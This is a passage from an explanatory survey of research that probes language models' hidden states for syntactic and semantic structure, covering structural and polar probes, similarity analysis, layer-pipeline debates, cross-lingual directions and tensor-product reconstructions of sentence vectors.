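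Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, applied the same idea to the relations a text describes rather than the relations between its words. Their short texts described orderings of variables, layouts of objects, family trees, metro maps, or who helps and follows whom, as in *The pilot follows the teacher. The farmer is helped by the teacher.* They shuffled the statements and often reversed them, writing *Joseph is the son of James* instead of *James is the dad of Joseph*. Each text ended with a list of all the people or objects in a fixed order, and the probe read the vectors at those final mentions. The distance between two names in the list therefore did not indicate how they were related.

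In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation with the true structure was about 0.80 for which entities were related and 0.50 to 0.70 for the type of relation. Both were near zero in an untrained copy. New wordings for the relations reduced the scores slightly, and new names reduced them much more. Scores also fell as the structures grew. For metro maps and for who does what to whom, adding two entities cut the score for relation type by more than half. The 2026 results support a common way of encoding small sets of relations, but they give less reason to expect it to hold for large ones.

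Some of these structures cannot fit the scheme exactly. Metro stations may be close together in space but far apart along the lines, and one person may have several siblings, who can't all lie at the same point. Diego-Simón and colleagues also added a relation's direction to the hidden state of the correct answer in a question-answering task. This changed the probability of that answer, so the directions have some effect on the model's output.

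### Which links the probes get wrong

A probe's average score on ordinary text doesn't show whether it handles sentences in which words that are close together are far apart in the parse tree, or the reverse. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post about the 2019 paper, made a first attempt to test this.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives examples in which several plural nouns separate a singular subject from its verb. The probe on BERT-large kept the subject and verb close together in all of them, although it made mistakes elsewhere, such as attaching *the* to a verb. The post left a systematic study for later.

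Diego-Simón and colleagues carried out such a study in 2025, with probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They first sorted the links in ordinary text by three properties: the linear distance between the two words, the depth of the head in the tree, and surprisal. Surprisal measures how unpredictable a word is for the model:

*surprisal = −log p(word | preceding words)*

Accuracy fell as linear distance and depth increased, but surprisal hardly affected it. For heads ten links below the root, the probes were about as accurate as the hidden states alone.

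In ordinary text these properties tend to vary together, so the team also generated 80,000 sentences that separate them. To vary linear distance alone, they put adverbs between subject and verb, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe.

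Sentences with nested clauses help separate the effects of depth and linear distance. In *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*, the innermost subject and verb, *fox* and *protects*, are deepest in the tree but next to each other in the sentence. The probes were more accurate on this link than on the outer ones, so linear distance mattered more than depth. In *The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves*, where the clauses follow one another, each subject is equally close to its verb. Accuracy on such sentences fell with depth but recovered somewhat at the end of the sentence.

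The most damaging result is that the polar probe tended to link the verb to both *mouse* and *cat* in sentences as simple as *The mouse by the cat moves*. This is the same error that appeared above when *cat* moved to (0.3, 0.8). A tree of six words has only five links, so a false link has to displace a correct one. In these sentences, the displaced link was often the one between the preposition and its noun, *by* and *cat*. The problem was milder in BERT-large.

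Errors were more frequent when the attractor had the same number as the subject, as in *The mouse by the cat moves*, than when it differed, as in *The mouse by the cats moves*. They were also more frequent when the verb form was ungrammatical. Agreement therefore seems to help the probe identify the subject, and the probe seems to choose the nearest noun when agreement does not single out one noun. People are also prone to agreement errors after attractors, but they have no trouble understanding who is moving in a sentence this short.

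Diego-Simón and colleagues consider several explanations. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which could bias the probe towards short links. The models may also represent the structure imperfectly, or represent it well but in a curved form that a linear map distorts.

*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) addresses the last possibility by replacing the linear map with nonlinear functions, while still trying to match tree distances. One of these functions gave a modest but consistent improvement across the languages tested, which suggests that some syntactic information is not linearly encoded. The improvement doesn't overturn the earlier findings, since the linear probe already recovers most links. The nonlinear probe is also more flexible, so its success is weaker evidence about the network. The 2025 tests did not include nonlinear probes, so we don't know whether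 one would avoid the false link between *cat* and *moves*.

### Trees for nonsense words

A probe may get a tree right partly by using the meanings of the words. Anyone who knows the words *dog*, *chased* and *cat* can guess how they are related before looking at the grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed this help by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in parsed sentences with invented words. The new words had regular English endings and matched the originals in grammatical form. Words such as *the* and *by* were unchanged, as were the correct trees. The approach follows Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", in which readers can recognise the grammar of *the slithy toves* without knowing what toves are.

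Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on normal sentences and tested them on nonsense ones. One was the structural probe. The other, the perceptron probe, has the same form but is trained to get the spanning tree right instead of the individual distances. If the probes relied only on syntax, their scores should have stayed the same. The perceptron probe's attachment scores on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 fell by an average of 15.4 points, but BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than static word vectors combined with word positions.

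The structural probe did worse. Its baseline ignored the words and predicted the most common links in training sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline in rank correlation shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

These results can be reconciled with the finding that surprisal hardly matters, because a surprising word is still one whose word class and usual partners the network has learned from other texts. The network has no such knowledge of an invented word. The probes appear to depend on this knowledge, whether or not the words are predictable in context.

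The drop doesn't measure exactly how much of the original score was due to meaning, because the probes had never encountered nonsense words in training and the networks may represent such words unusually. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say a fair test of the networks would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few invented words to do this. They conclude only that the probes' scores on normal text do not isolate syntax, and they draw no conclusion about the networks.

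They also point out that predicting an unlabelled tree without directions is relatively easy. Five words can form only 125 such trees, and some are much more common than others. With directions and the 36 labels of their annotation scheme, the number rises to 5 × 125 × 36⁴, or just over a billion. This is a reason to give more weight to the polar probe's labelled scores than to its higher unlabelled ones.

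### Which grammar the vectors match

All of these scores depend on the annotation scheme. In *The mouse by the cat moves*, Universal Dependencies joins *cat* directly to *mouse*. Another scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), puts *by* between them, so the distance from *mouse* to *cat* is 2 instead of 1. The schemes also treat auxiliary verbs differently. In *The dog has chased the cat*, the root is *chased* in Universal Dependencies and *has* in SUD.

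Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained probes on both kinds of tree in 13 languages, using ELMo and a multilingual version of BERT. They combined the distance and depth probes to obtain directed trees. Universal Dependencies fitted better on average, by 3 points at BERT's seventh layer and by 4 points when the probe used all layers. The difference was more than 10 points in Italian and Japanese, but in Basque and Turkish the other scheme fitted better in some layers. The study trained separate probes for each language, so it did not test whether languages share one tree geometry.

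The probe's higher accuracy on Universal Dependencies may come from its difficulty with tall trees, rather than from the networks themselves following that scheme. The rival scheme produces taller trees, with an average height of 5.9 links compared with 4.2, and across languages the difference in height between the schemes correlated strongly with the difference in probe accuracy (*r* = 0.82). In the 2025 tests, probes lost accuracy on deep links even within a single scheme. Kulmizev and colleagues also trained ordinary parsers on top of BERT, allowing its weights to change, and these did almost equally well on both schemes, at 89.9% and 89.6%. BERT's vectors are thus a workable starting point for either scheme, and the gap appears only when distances are required to match the tree.

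Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for distinctions that tree distance leaves out. They took these from the Minimalist Program, Noam Chomsky's theory in which grammar assembles a sentence step by step. At certain points it completes a stretch of structure, called a phase, whose interior later steps can no longer reach. Chen and Chin compared three kinds of question, in which *what* has moved to the front from its place after the last verb:

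| Question | Phase boundaries that *what* crosses | Links from *him* or *he* to the last verb | Probe distance between those two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | 1 | baseline |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | 1 | longer than baseline |
| What did she think he ate? | 3 | 1 | shorter than baseline |

A probe that measured only tree distance would give the same result for all three. But in most layers of each of the 13 language models tested, the distance was longer in the second question and shorter in the third. The changes were modest, about 0.1 to 0.3 compared with baseline probe distances of around 2 to 3. The extra word *to* could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one, because *he ate* and *him eat* are both pairs of neighbouring words.

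Chen and Chin explain the pattern by assuming that words inside the same completed phase are drawn together. The subject and verb share a full clause, which counts as a phase, in *think he ate* but not in *expect him to eat*, where a smaller phase boundary separates them. That smaller boundary is also present in *he ate*, so the explanation works only if sharing a clause has a stronger effect than this boundary. Phase theory does not cover distances between vectors, and Chen and Chin present their account as one possible explanation.

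The difference may also have a less theoretical explanation. *He ate* is an ordinary subject and verb, with the pronoun in its subject form, whereas *him eat* is not. A probe trained on everyday text may come closer to the correct distance of 1 for the ordinary pair. The difference persisted in all 13 models when both kinds of sentence used *expect* (*expect he ate* and *expect him to eat*). That rules out the meaning of the first verb as the cause, but not the form of the pronoun.

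In a further experiment, Chen and Chin kept the words of the sentence fixed but replaced the hidden state of *expect* with that of a verb like *think*, or the reverse, and measured the distances again. Phase theory predicts that swapping in a verb like *think* will move *what* further from the pronoun and the pronoun closer to its verb, and that the reverse swap will do the opposite. All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. Swapping verbs of the same kind had no consistent effect. So in those eight models, the first verb influences how the following clause is arranged, and the form of the pronoun cannot be the whole explanation.

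The vectors therefore distinguish kinds of clause that have the same tree distances. This is weaker evidence for phases, because almost every theory of grammar distinguishes clauses with a tensed verb from clauses with an infinitive. Universal Dependencies also records whether a verb is an infinitive, though not as a distance. To favour the Minimalist analysis over its rivals, an experiment would need sentences for which the theories predict different distances. The clearest comparison of that kind so far is between the two dependency schemes, and its result depended largely on the height of the trees.

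## Comparing layers, sentence types and languages

A structural probe can discard any information in the vectors that is unrelated to the tree, so it can succeed even if the tree accounts for only a small part of how the vectors are arranged. Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists developed for brain recordings, compares the whole arrangement. If a network organises its vectors by syntax, sentences with similar trees should have similar vectors.

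### Two tables of similarities

Take the sentences *The mouse moves* (A), *The cat sleeps* (B) and *The cat chases the mouse* (C). Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, measure the similarity of two constituent trees by counting the fragments they share, such as a noun phrase made of a determiner and a noun. They first replace every word with the same placeholder, so that only structure counts. Since large trees have more fragments to share, they then scale the count *K*:

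*K′(t₁, t₂) = K(t₁, t₂) / √(K(t₁, t₁) K(t₂, t₂))*

With simple trees for the three sentences, A has 24 matches with itself, C has 90 with itself, and A and C have 18 with each other. The similarity of A and C is therefore 18/√(24 × 90) = 0.39. A and B have the same tree, so their similarity is 1. Next, we compute the similarity of the sentences' vectors for the same three pairs. The table gives invented values for two networks.

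| Pair | Trees | Vectors, network 1 | Vectors, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with trees | | 0.98 | −0.92 |

Network 1 groups the sentences by structure. Network 2 seems to group them by vocabulary, since C shares *mouse* with A and *cat* with B. The method never compares a vector with a tree directly, so it works for any two kinds of description as long as similarities can be calculated within each. It also uses no trained probe that could memorise the answers.

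Chrupała and Alishahi first tried the method on recurrent networks that read arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)). When a network had been trained to compute the value of each expression, a probe could predict the depth of the expression's tree from its vectors (*r* = 0.70), but the similarities among the vectors barely correlated with those among the trees (0.01). A probe can thus detect information that has little influence on how the vectors are arranged overall. A network trained to rewrite expressions with the operator first, which requires their structure, scored 0.97 with the probe and 0.53 with similarity analysis. An untrained network scored 0.80 with the probe and −0.33 with similarity analysis, so the 0.53 understates how much training changed.

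They then compared vectors for 2,002 English sentences with hand-annotated trees. For BERT-large, they used the vector at a special marker that precedes each sentence.

| Sentence vectors, after Chrupała and Alishahi | Large fragments count less | All fragments count fully |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| BERT-large, random weights, best layer | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| BERT-large, trained, best layer | 0.32 | 0.18 |
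| BERT-large, trained, last layer | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Training clearly increases the match, but a correlation of 0.32 means tree similarity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in vector similarity. A second version of the method describes each sentence by its similarities to 200 reference sentences and fits a regression from the vector similarities to the tree similarities. Like a probe, the regression can give more weight to the relevant part of the representation. It raised the best score for trained BERT to 0.70, but it also raised the scores to 0.53 for random weights and 0.50 for word counts.

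### Which noun shapes the verb's vector

Similarity analysis can also compare rival hypotheses about the same vectors. *Picking BERT's Brain* (Lepori and McCoy, 2020) generated sentences such as *The doctors by the cars are ugly* and took the vector of *is* or *are* from BERT's last layer. The two nouns always had the same number, so agreement could not be used to identify the subject. In this construction, the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns.

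For each hypothesis, Lepori and McCoy built a set of artificial vectors by joining a fixed word vector for the verb to one for a noun. The noun was the subject in the first set, the other noun in the sentence in the second, and a random noun from outside the sentence in the third. If BERT's verb vectors mainly reflect the subject, the similarities among them should best match the similarities within the first set. Lepori and McCoy did the same for pronouns, replacing the subject with the noun the pronoun refers to.

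| Word, after Lepori and McCoy | Subject or noun referred to | Other noun | Noun from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
| Verb after a relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |
| *Himself* and similar | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| *Him* and similar | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

The grammatically related noun has the largest effect in every row. The absolute values matter little, because half of each artificial vector describes the verb or pronoun itself. With the last column as the baseline, the other noun has almost half the subject's effect after a prepositional phrase and about three quarters of it after a relative clause. The verb's vector reflects the subject most but also clearly reflects the attractor, which fits the polar probe's error.

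In the verb sentences the subject is always the first noun, so BERT might simply favour first nouns. The pronoun sentences make that less likely. In *The person believes that the politician loves himself*, the pronoun refers to the second noun. If *him* replaces *himself*, it can only refer to the first. The correct noun had the larger effect in both cases. Lepori and McCoy had also trained classifiers to answer the same questions, with little success. For the verbs, none did better than always choosing the more common answer.

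Lepori and McCoy also applied the method to whole sentences, again using the vector at BERT's opening marker. In sentences like *The person moves a lamp*, this vector reflected the verb most (0.301), then the object (0.185) and the subject (0.113). The verb's top ranking matches the dependency tree, which has the main verb as its root. But the tree doesn't explain why the object ranks above the subject, since both are one link from the verb, and Lepori and McCoy have no explanation for it.

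### Separating syntax from meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, extended this kind of comparison to DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. They used other language models to generate roughly 2,000 pairs of English sentences with the same part-of-speech template but unrelated meanings. For example, *The weary traveler stopped at an inn* and *A clever fox hid behind a bush* both consist of a determiner, adjective, noun, past-tense verb, preposition, determiner and noun. To study meaning, they paired the original sentences with paraphrases that had a different structure. For example, *We must carefully observe the rules* was paired with *The rules must be followed with care*.

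To compute their similarity score, they found the closest other original to each original sentence and checked how close the partners of those two sentences were to each other. They then did the same starting from the partners. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and about 0 for randomly paired sentences.

When Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end, sentences with the same template scored above 0.7 in every layer. Averaging the vectors instead, which discards token order, lowered the score but kept it above 0.4. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the very end.

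To isolate syntax, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of sentences that share a template. The meanings differ and should largely cancel out, leaving a vector *S*, the syntactic centroid. For meaning, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish to get a semantic centroid *T*. Neither average includes the sentence itself. They then removed the part of the sentence vector *X* that lies along the centroid:

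*X − (X·S / |S|²) S*

If *X* is (3, 4) and *S* is (2, 0), then *X·S* is 6 and |*S*|² is 4. The formula subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4), which is perpendicular to *S*. Subtracting the centroid itself would be a mistake, because if a sentence and its paraphrase have almost no component along the centroid, the subtraction gives both the same new component and makes them look more alike.

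Removing the syntactic centroid greatly reduced the similarity of sentences with the same template, and removing the semantic centroid did the same for paraphrases, mostly in the central layers. As a control, Acevedo and colleagues removed the centroid of a different, randomly chosen template or sentence. This generally had a smaller effect, so the reduction was not just the result of deleting a direction. However, removing the wrong syntactic centroid also had a strong effect in the middle layers when tokens were joined end to end, which they do not explain.

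The main result is that removing meaning left syntactic similarity largely intact, while removing syntax reduced the similarity of paraphrases, especially in the central layers, though less than removing meaning did. The wrong semantic centroid had about the same small effect on syntactic similarity as the right one. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax also deletes information that meaning depends on, such as the position of each noun relative to the verb. They consider this asymmetry compatible with the view that syntax is an autonomous part of language.

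Their own probes complicate this conclusion. One identified which of 96 templates a sentence followed, and the other tested whether the correct paraphrase was among the three sentences with the most similar vectors. The table shows the best layer in each case.

| DeepSeek-V3 vectors, after Acevedo and colleagues | Template identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85% | 85% |
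| Meaning removed | 85% | 66% |
| Syntax removed | 10% | 90% |
| Wrong semantic centroid removed | 85% | 83% |
| Wrong syntactic centroid removed | 81% | 85% |

Here, removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find. The same happened in two smaller models, with increases from 91% to 92% in Qwen2-7B and from 55% to 64% in Gemma 3-12B. This is probably because the paraphrases were written to differ in structure, so removing syntax brings the two vectors closer together. Both tests show that syntax survives the removal of meaning, but whether removing syntax damages meaning depends on how it is measured.

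A part-of-speech template is also only a stand-in for structure, as Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge. *She cut the bread with a knife* and *She knew the man with a beard* share a template, but *with a knife* belongs to the verb and *with a beard* belongs to the noun. Acevedo and colleagues checked examples of every template and found that most templates corresponded to a single structure in practice, but this doesn't show that the network represents that structure. A network that represented only the order of word classes could also place sentences with the same template close together. This is a serious possibility because scores are high even in the earliest layers, where vectors contain little context.

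Together, the centroids account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors in the central layers. The rest may include syntax and meaning that simple averages miss, as well as other kinds of information. All the sentences had ten words or fewer.

### Do the layers form a pipeline?

Older language software often worked in stages. One program labelled the parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) proposed that BERT represents these steps in the same order from its lower to its higher layers, an idea that became very influential.

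One of their two measures, the expected layer, comes from a series of probes. The first receives only the lowest layers, and each later probe receives one more layer than the one before. If Δ(*l*) is the improvement from adding layer *l*, then

*expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)*

A task's expected layer can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose layer 1 improves the scores on two tasks by 8 points each. The first task gains another 2 points at layer 2, and the second gains another 2 at layer 20. Their expected layers are (8 + 4)/10 = 1.2 and (8 + 40)/10 = 4.8. The second task appears to belong much higher in the network, although most of the improvement on both tasks comes from layer 1.

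Something similar happens in the real data. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, point out that for all eight tasks in the original study, the largest gain came within the first four of BERT-large's 24 layers, and for six of them it came at the first layer. The gains on semantic tasks were more spread out across the layers, which raises their expected layer. The expected layer correlated strongly with the order of the pipeline (*r* = 0.93), but the other original measure, based on the weight a probe gives to each layer, correlated only weakly (*r* = 0.32).

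Niu and colleagues also trained a new probe that sets the weights of layers and word positions separately for each sentence. It used lower layers for surface properties such as sentence length, but the layers it used did not separate syntactic tasks from semantic ones. The layers it weighted most heavily also varied between sentences and between training runs. They conclude that the evidence for a pipeline is inconclusive and fits equally well with syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

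Context length, the number of words a prediction has to span, can reverse the order of two tasks. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, grouped test examples by context length. Within every length range, dependency labels had a lower expected layer than the names of people and places. But when the dependencies all spanned nine or more words and the names three to five, dependencies had the higher expected layer. Varying the mix of lengths could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks. Context length may also have contributed to the layer pattern for constituents in translation encoders.

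Work on newer models gives little support to a strict sequence in which each layer finishes one kind of analysis and passes the result on. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, for each word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its lexeme, the base word that *walk* and *walked* share. In English, linear probes identified inflection with about 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer. Accuracy on lexemes started at 80% to 100% and fell with depth, most sharply in models like BERT.

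Selectivity was 40 to 60 points for inflection but close to zero for lexemes. The low figure for lexemes is expected, because a probe can recognise the word form and memorise which base word goes with it. There are also far more lexemes than inflectional categories, and rare lexemes cause many of the errors, so Li and Subramani accept that task difficulty may explain part of the decline.

Syntactic similarity also stays high throughout DeepSeek-V3, while semantic similarity is concentrated in the central layers. Meaning emerges later than syntax but doesn't replace it, which Acevedo and colleagues regard as partial confirmation of the pipeline. The timing varies between models. In Gemma 3-12B, semantic similarity peaked much earlier and then dipped.

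Graichen and colleagues found 56 probing studies that report where syntactic information is strongest, most often in the middle layers. The studies usually describe syntax as stronger in those layers without claiming it is absent from the others, and they draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places. In Chrupała and Alishahi's experiment, for instance, the match with parse trees peaked between layers 15 and 22 of 24. Graichen and colleagues favour describing the change across layers as gradual and overlapping rather than as a series of separate modules.

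### Do languages share the same directions?

Layer patterns recur across languages. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same order of tasks for Dutch in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, although the most informative layers come earlier in the multilingual model. Li and Subramani found that probes could identify inflection with over 90% accuracy in most layers for English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, and with about 80% to 90% accuracy for Turkish. Accuracy for lexemes varied more. It fell from 95% to 25% across the layers for Turkish, but stayed at 60% to 80% in the later layers for Russian and Chinese. Turkish builds words from many endings, so a probe has to learn many rare forms.

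These similarities don't show that languages share a geometry. To detect a shared geometry, researchers have to train a probe on one language and test it on another. Suppose a multilingual network places English subjects in direction *e₁* from their verbs and Turkish subjects in a perpendicular direction, *e₂*. Separate probes trained on English and Turkish could each be perfectly accurate on its own language, at the same layer, but the English probe would fail on Turkish.

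Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) ran this test in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, using the structural probe and 11 languages. Probes trained on other languages recovered much of the tree structure of a held-out language, so the part of the space that encodes tree distance is approximately shared. They also took the difference between the vectors of each pair of linked words, as the polar probe later did, and looked at how these differences clustered without using labels. The clusters largely matched the relations in Universal Dependencies, such as subject and object, and included examples from different languages.

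This transfer is much stronger evidence than similar accuracy in separate languages, but the annotation scheme and word classes may both help the probe to transfer. Universal Dependencies aims to give equivalent sentences in different languages similar trees. It links content words directly, so an English noun with a preposition and a Finnish noun with a case ending can have the same link to the rest of the sentence. Word classes may help if nouns and verbs occupy the same regions of the space in every language. They probably also contribute to the link directions within a single language.

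The semantic centroids provide newer evidence that languages share directions, in this case for meaning. Acevedo and colleagues computed them without any English, yet removing them from English sentences strongly reduced the similarity of English paraphrases, so the vectors of the translations must share a component with the English ones. Averaging over four languages worked about as well as averaging over six. The syntactic centroids came only from English sentences, so the experiment did not test whether a Turkish or Chinese sentence has a comparable component for its structure. A more direct test of whether a network relies on shared directions is to use vectors from one language to change a grammatical feature, such as number, in another.

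## Rebuilding representations from roles and fillers

Most of the methods described so far start from a network's vectors and look for grammar in them. Shen and colleagues instead predicted a word's vector from its linguistic features, but they did not test whether the network could use the predicted vectors. Other researchers build a vector from the words of a sentence and their positions, substitute it for the network's own vector, and check whether the network still produces the right output.

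### The binding problem and tensor products

A formula for sentence vectors first has to solve the binding problem, because adding word vectors loses the order of the words. If the vector for *cats* is (1, 0) and the vector for *dogs* is (0, 1), then *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* both add up to (1, 1) plus the vector for *chase*.

Smolensky's tensor product representation also has a vector for each position in the structure. The positions are called roles, and the words that occupy them are called fillers. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1); we leave out the verb to keep the matrices small. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a matrix with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. Adding the matrices for all the filler-role pairs gives the representation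 of the sentence.

| Sentence | Subject pair | Object pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | cats ⊗ subject = [1 0; 0 0] | dogs ⊗ object = [0 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] |
| dogs chase cats | dogs ⊗ subject = [0 0; 1 0] | cats ⊗ object = [0 1; 0 0] | [0 1; 1 0] |

The two sentences now have different matrices. To find the subject, we multiply each matrix by the subject role, an operation known as unbinding:

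*[1 0; 0 1] (1, 0) = (1, 0) = cats*

*[0 1; 1 0] (1, 0) = (0, 1) = dogs*

This is so simple because the two roles are perpendicular. If the object role were (1, 1), the matrix for *cats chase dogs* would be [1 0; 1 1], and multiplying it by the subject role would give (1, 1), a mixture of both animals. Multiplying by (1, −1) instead still gives *cats*, because this vector's product with the subject role is 1 and its product with the object role is 0. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, state the general condition. Exact unbinding requires a vector *uⱼ* for each role *rⱼ* such that

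*rᵢ · uⱼ = 1* if *i = j*, and *0* otherwise

These vectors exist if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If all roles have the same vector, the method reduces to adding the fillers, and the order is lost again.

Unbinding is a linear operation, like a linear probe, so if a network used tensor products, that would explain why linear probes can find the subject of a sentence. But a successful probe doesn't show that a network uses tensor products. The network might instead have one vector for *cats as subject* and an unrelated one for *cats as object*, as in the scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised.

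### Replacing an encoder with a formula

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, looked for tensor products in networks not designed to use them. They later named their method DISCOVER. The experimenter first chooses a role scheme. In the sequence 5, 2, 4, a left-to-right scheme gives the digit 4 the role "third", a right-to-left scheme gives it the role "last", and a bidirectional scheme combines the two. A bag-of-words scheme gives every digit the same role and so ignores order.

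The experimenter then freezes the network and fits the filler vectors *fᵢ*, the role vectors *rᵢ*, a linear map *W* and a constant *b*, so that

*E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b*

comes as close as possible to the encoder's vectors. The map *W* is necessary because a network may store the same arrangement in rotated or stretched coordinates. Finally, the experimenter gives the formula's vectors to the network's own decoder, without further training, and counts how often the entire output is correct. This makes DISCOVER a test of use as well as form, since the output will be wrong if the formula misses something the decoder relies on. Success is not guaranteed, because the formula has none of the encoder's recurrence or nonlinear functions.

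In the 2018 experiments, small recurrent networks read sequences of up to six digits. They had to copy the sequence, reverse it, interleave it (taking digits alternately from the left and right ends) or sort it.

| Task, after McCoy and colleagues (2018) | Left-to-right roles | Right-to-left roles | Bidirectional roles | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reversing | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
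| Interleaving | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sorting | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

The best roles depend on the task. For sorting, which doesn't require the original order, the formula without order did almost as well as the others. The decoder's design also mattered, more than the encoder's. Tree positions fitted best when the decoder was tree-shaped. No scheme fitted a network that read and wrote in both directions, but that network itself copied only 83% of sequences correctly.

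The method found much less structure in four encoders trained on real sentences. On three of four language tasks, classifiers gave about the same results with bag-of-words vectors as with vectors that included structural roles. On the fourth, judging whether one sentence follows from another, structure helped some encoders. For one tree-based encoder, the classifier's decisions matched its original ones in 76% of cases with tree positions and 58% with a bag of words. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these encoders' training tasks did not depend much on sentence structure.

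A poor fit can also mean that the experimenter guessed the wrong roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) added a component that learns a scheme of up to 50 roles from the encoder's vectors. They applied it to a recurrent network that converts commands into actions, such as *jump opposite left* into "turn left, turn left, jump". The learned scheme led to the right output for 94.8% of commands, while no hand-made scheme did so for more than 44%.

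The learned roles have numbers instead of names, so Soulos and colleagues had to work out what they meant. Role 30 occurred only with the word *and*, while role 17 occurred only in commands containing *after*. Most of the others marked a word's position within its part of the command. The rules they wrote from these patterns predicted every role correctly in 98.7% of new commands.

They also introduced constituent surgery, which changes one part of a representation and leaves the rest alone. To change *jump opposite left* into *jump around left*, they subtracted the vector for *opposite* in its role *r* and added the vector for *around* in the same role:

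*E′ = E − W(opposite ⊗ r) + W(around ⊗ r)*

The decoder should then switch from two left turns and a jump to an alternating series of turns and jumps. These edits had the expected effect with high accuracy, even when made in succession. Each edit targets a single word in a single role, whereas the operators in the communication game transformed a whole message. But learned roles gave no clear evidence of structure in the four sentence encoders either.

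### What the full stop contains

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy and colleagues, August 2026) extended DISCOVER to large language models. These models have no single vector for a sentence, so the team used the vector at the full stop, the first position where a left-to-right model has processed the whole sentence. They examined five layers in each of seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20b.

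They first trained a separate decoder to write out the preceding sentence from this vector alone. On simple sentences such as *The spy helped the poet*, the decoder made no mistakes with either the original vectors or vectors from a formula with just three roles (subject, verb and object). But the subject is always the second word in these sentences, so the result can't distinguish grammar from word order.

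The next set of sentences did separate them, because it included passives, relative clauses, clauses joined by *and*, and clauses beginning with *when* or *before*. The decoder typically reproduced more than half of these sentences word for word. McCoy and colleagues compared syntactic roles with word-order roles and found that the word-order roles fitted much better. A syntactic role is the path of dependency labels from a word to the root, so *cat* in *The mouse by the cat moves* is "modifier of the subject of the main verb". A word-order role gives the word's position counted from both ends, so *cat* is "fifth from the left and second from the right".

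The decoder had been trained to output words in order, which might have favoured word-order roles. The team therefore trained new decoders to output a constituent tree or a dependency tree. Word-order roles still did best. The representation at the full stop seems mainly to preserve word order, from which a decoder can reconstruct the tree.

For these varied sentences, the decoder often did better with the formula's vectors than with the model's own. With the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reproduced 96% of sentences from the formula's vectors and 71% from the model's, although it was trained only on the model's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a role–filler structure but realises it imperfectly, and that the formula removes the noise. They favour Smolensky's view, called limitivism, that neural networks approximate symbolic systems without fully implementing them. However,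 some of what the formula removes may be information that the language model uses but this decoder did not need, such as information about meaning or upcoming text.

### GPT-OSS rewriting sentences

The decoder was not part of the language model, so these results don't show that the model uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing GPT-OSS's vectors while it performed six tasks. Three of the tasks were turning an active sentence into a passive one, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a statement into a question. The other three were arithmetic, syllogisms, and predicting the output of short programs.

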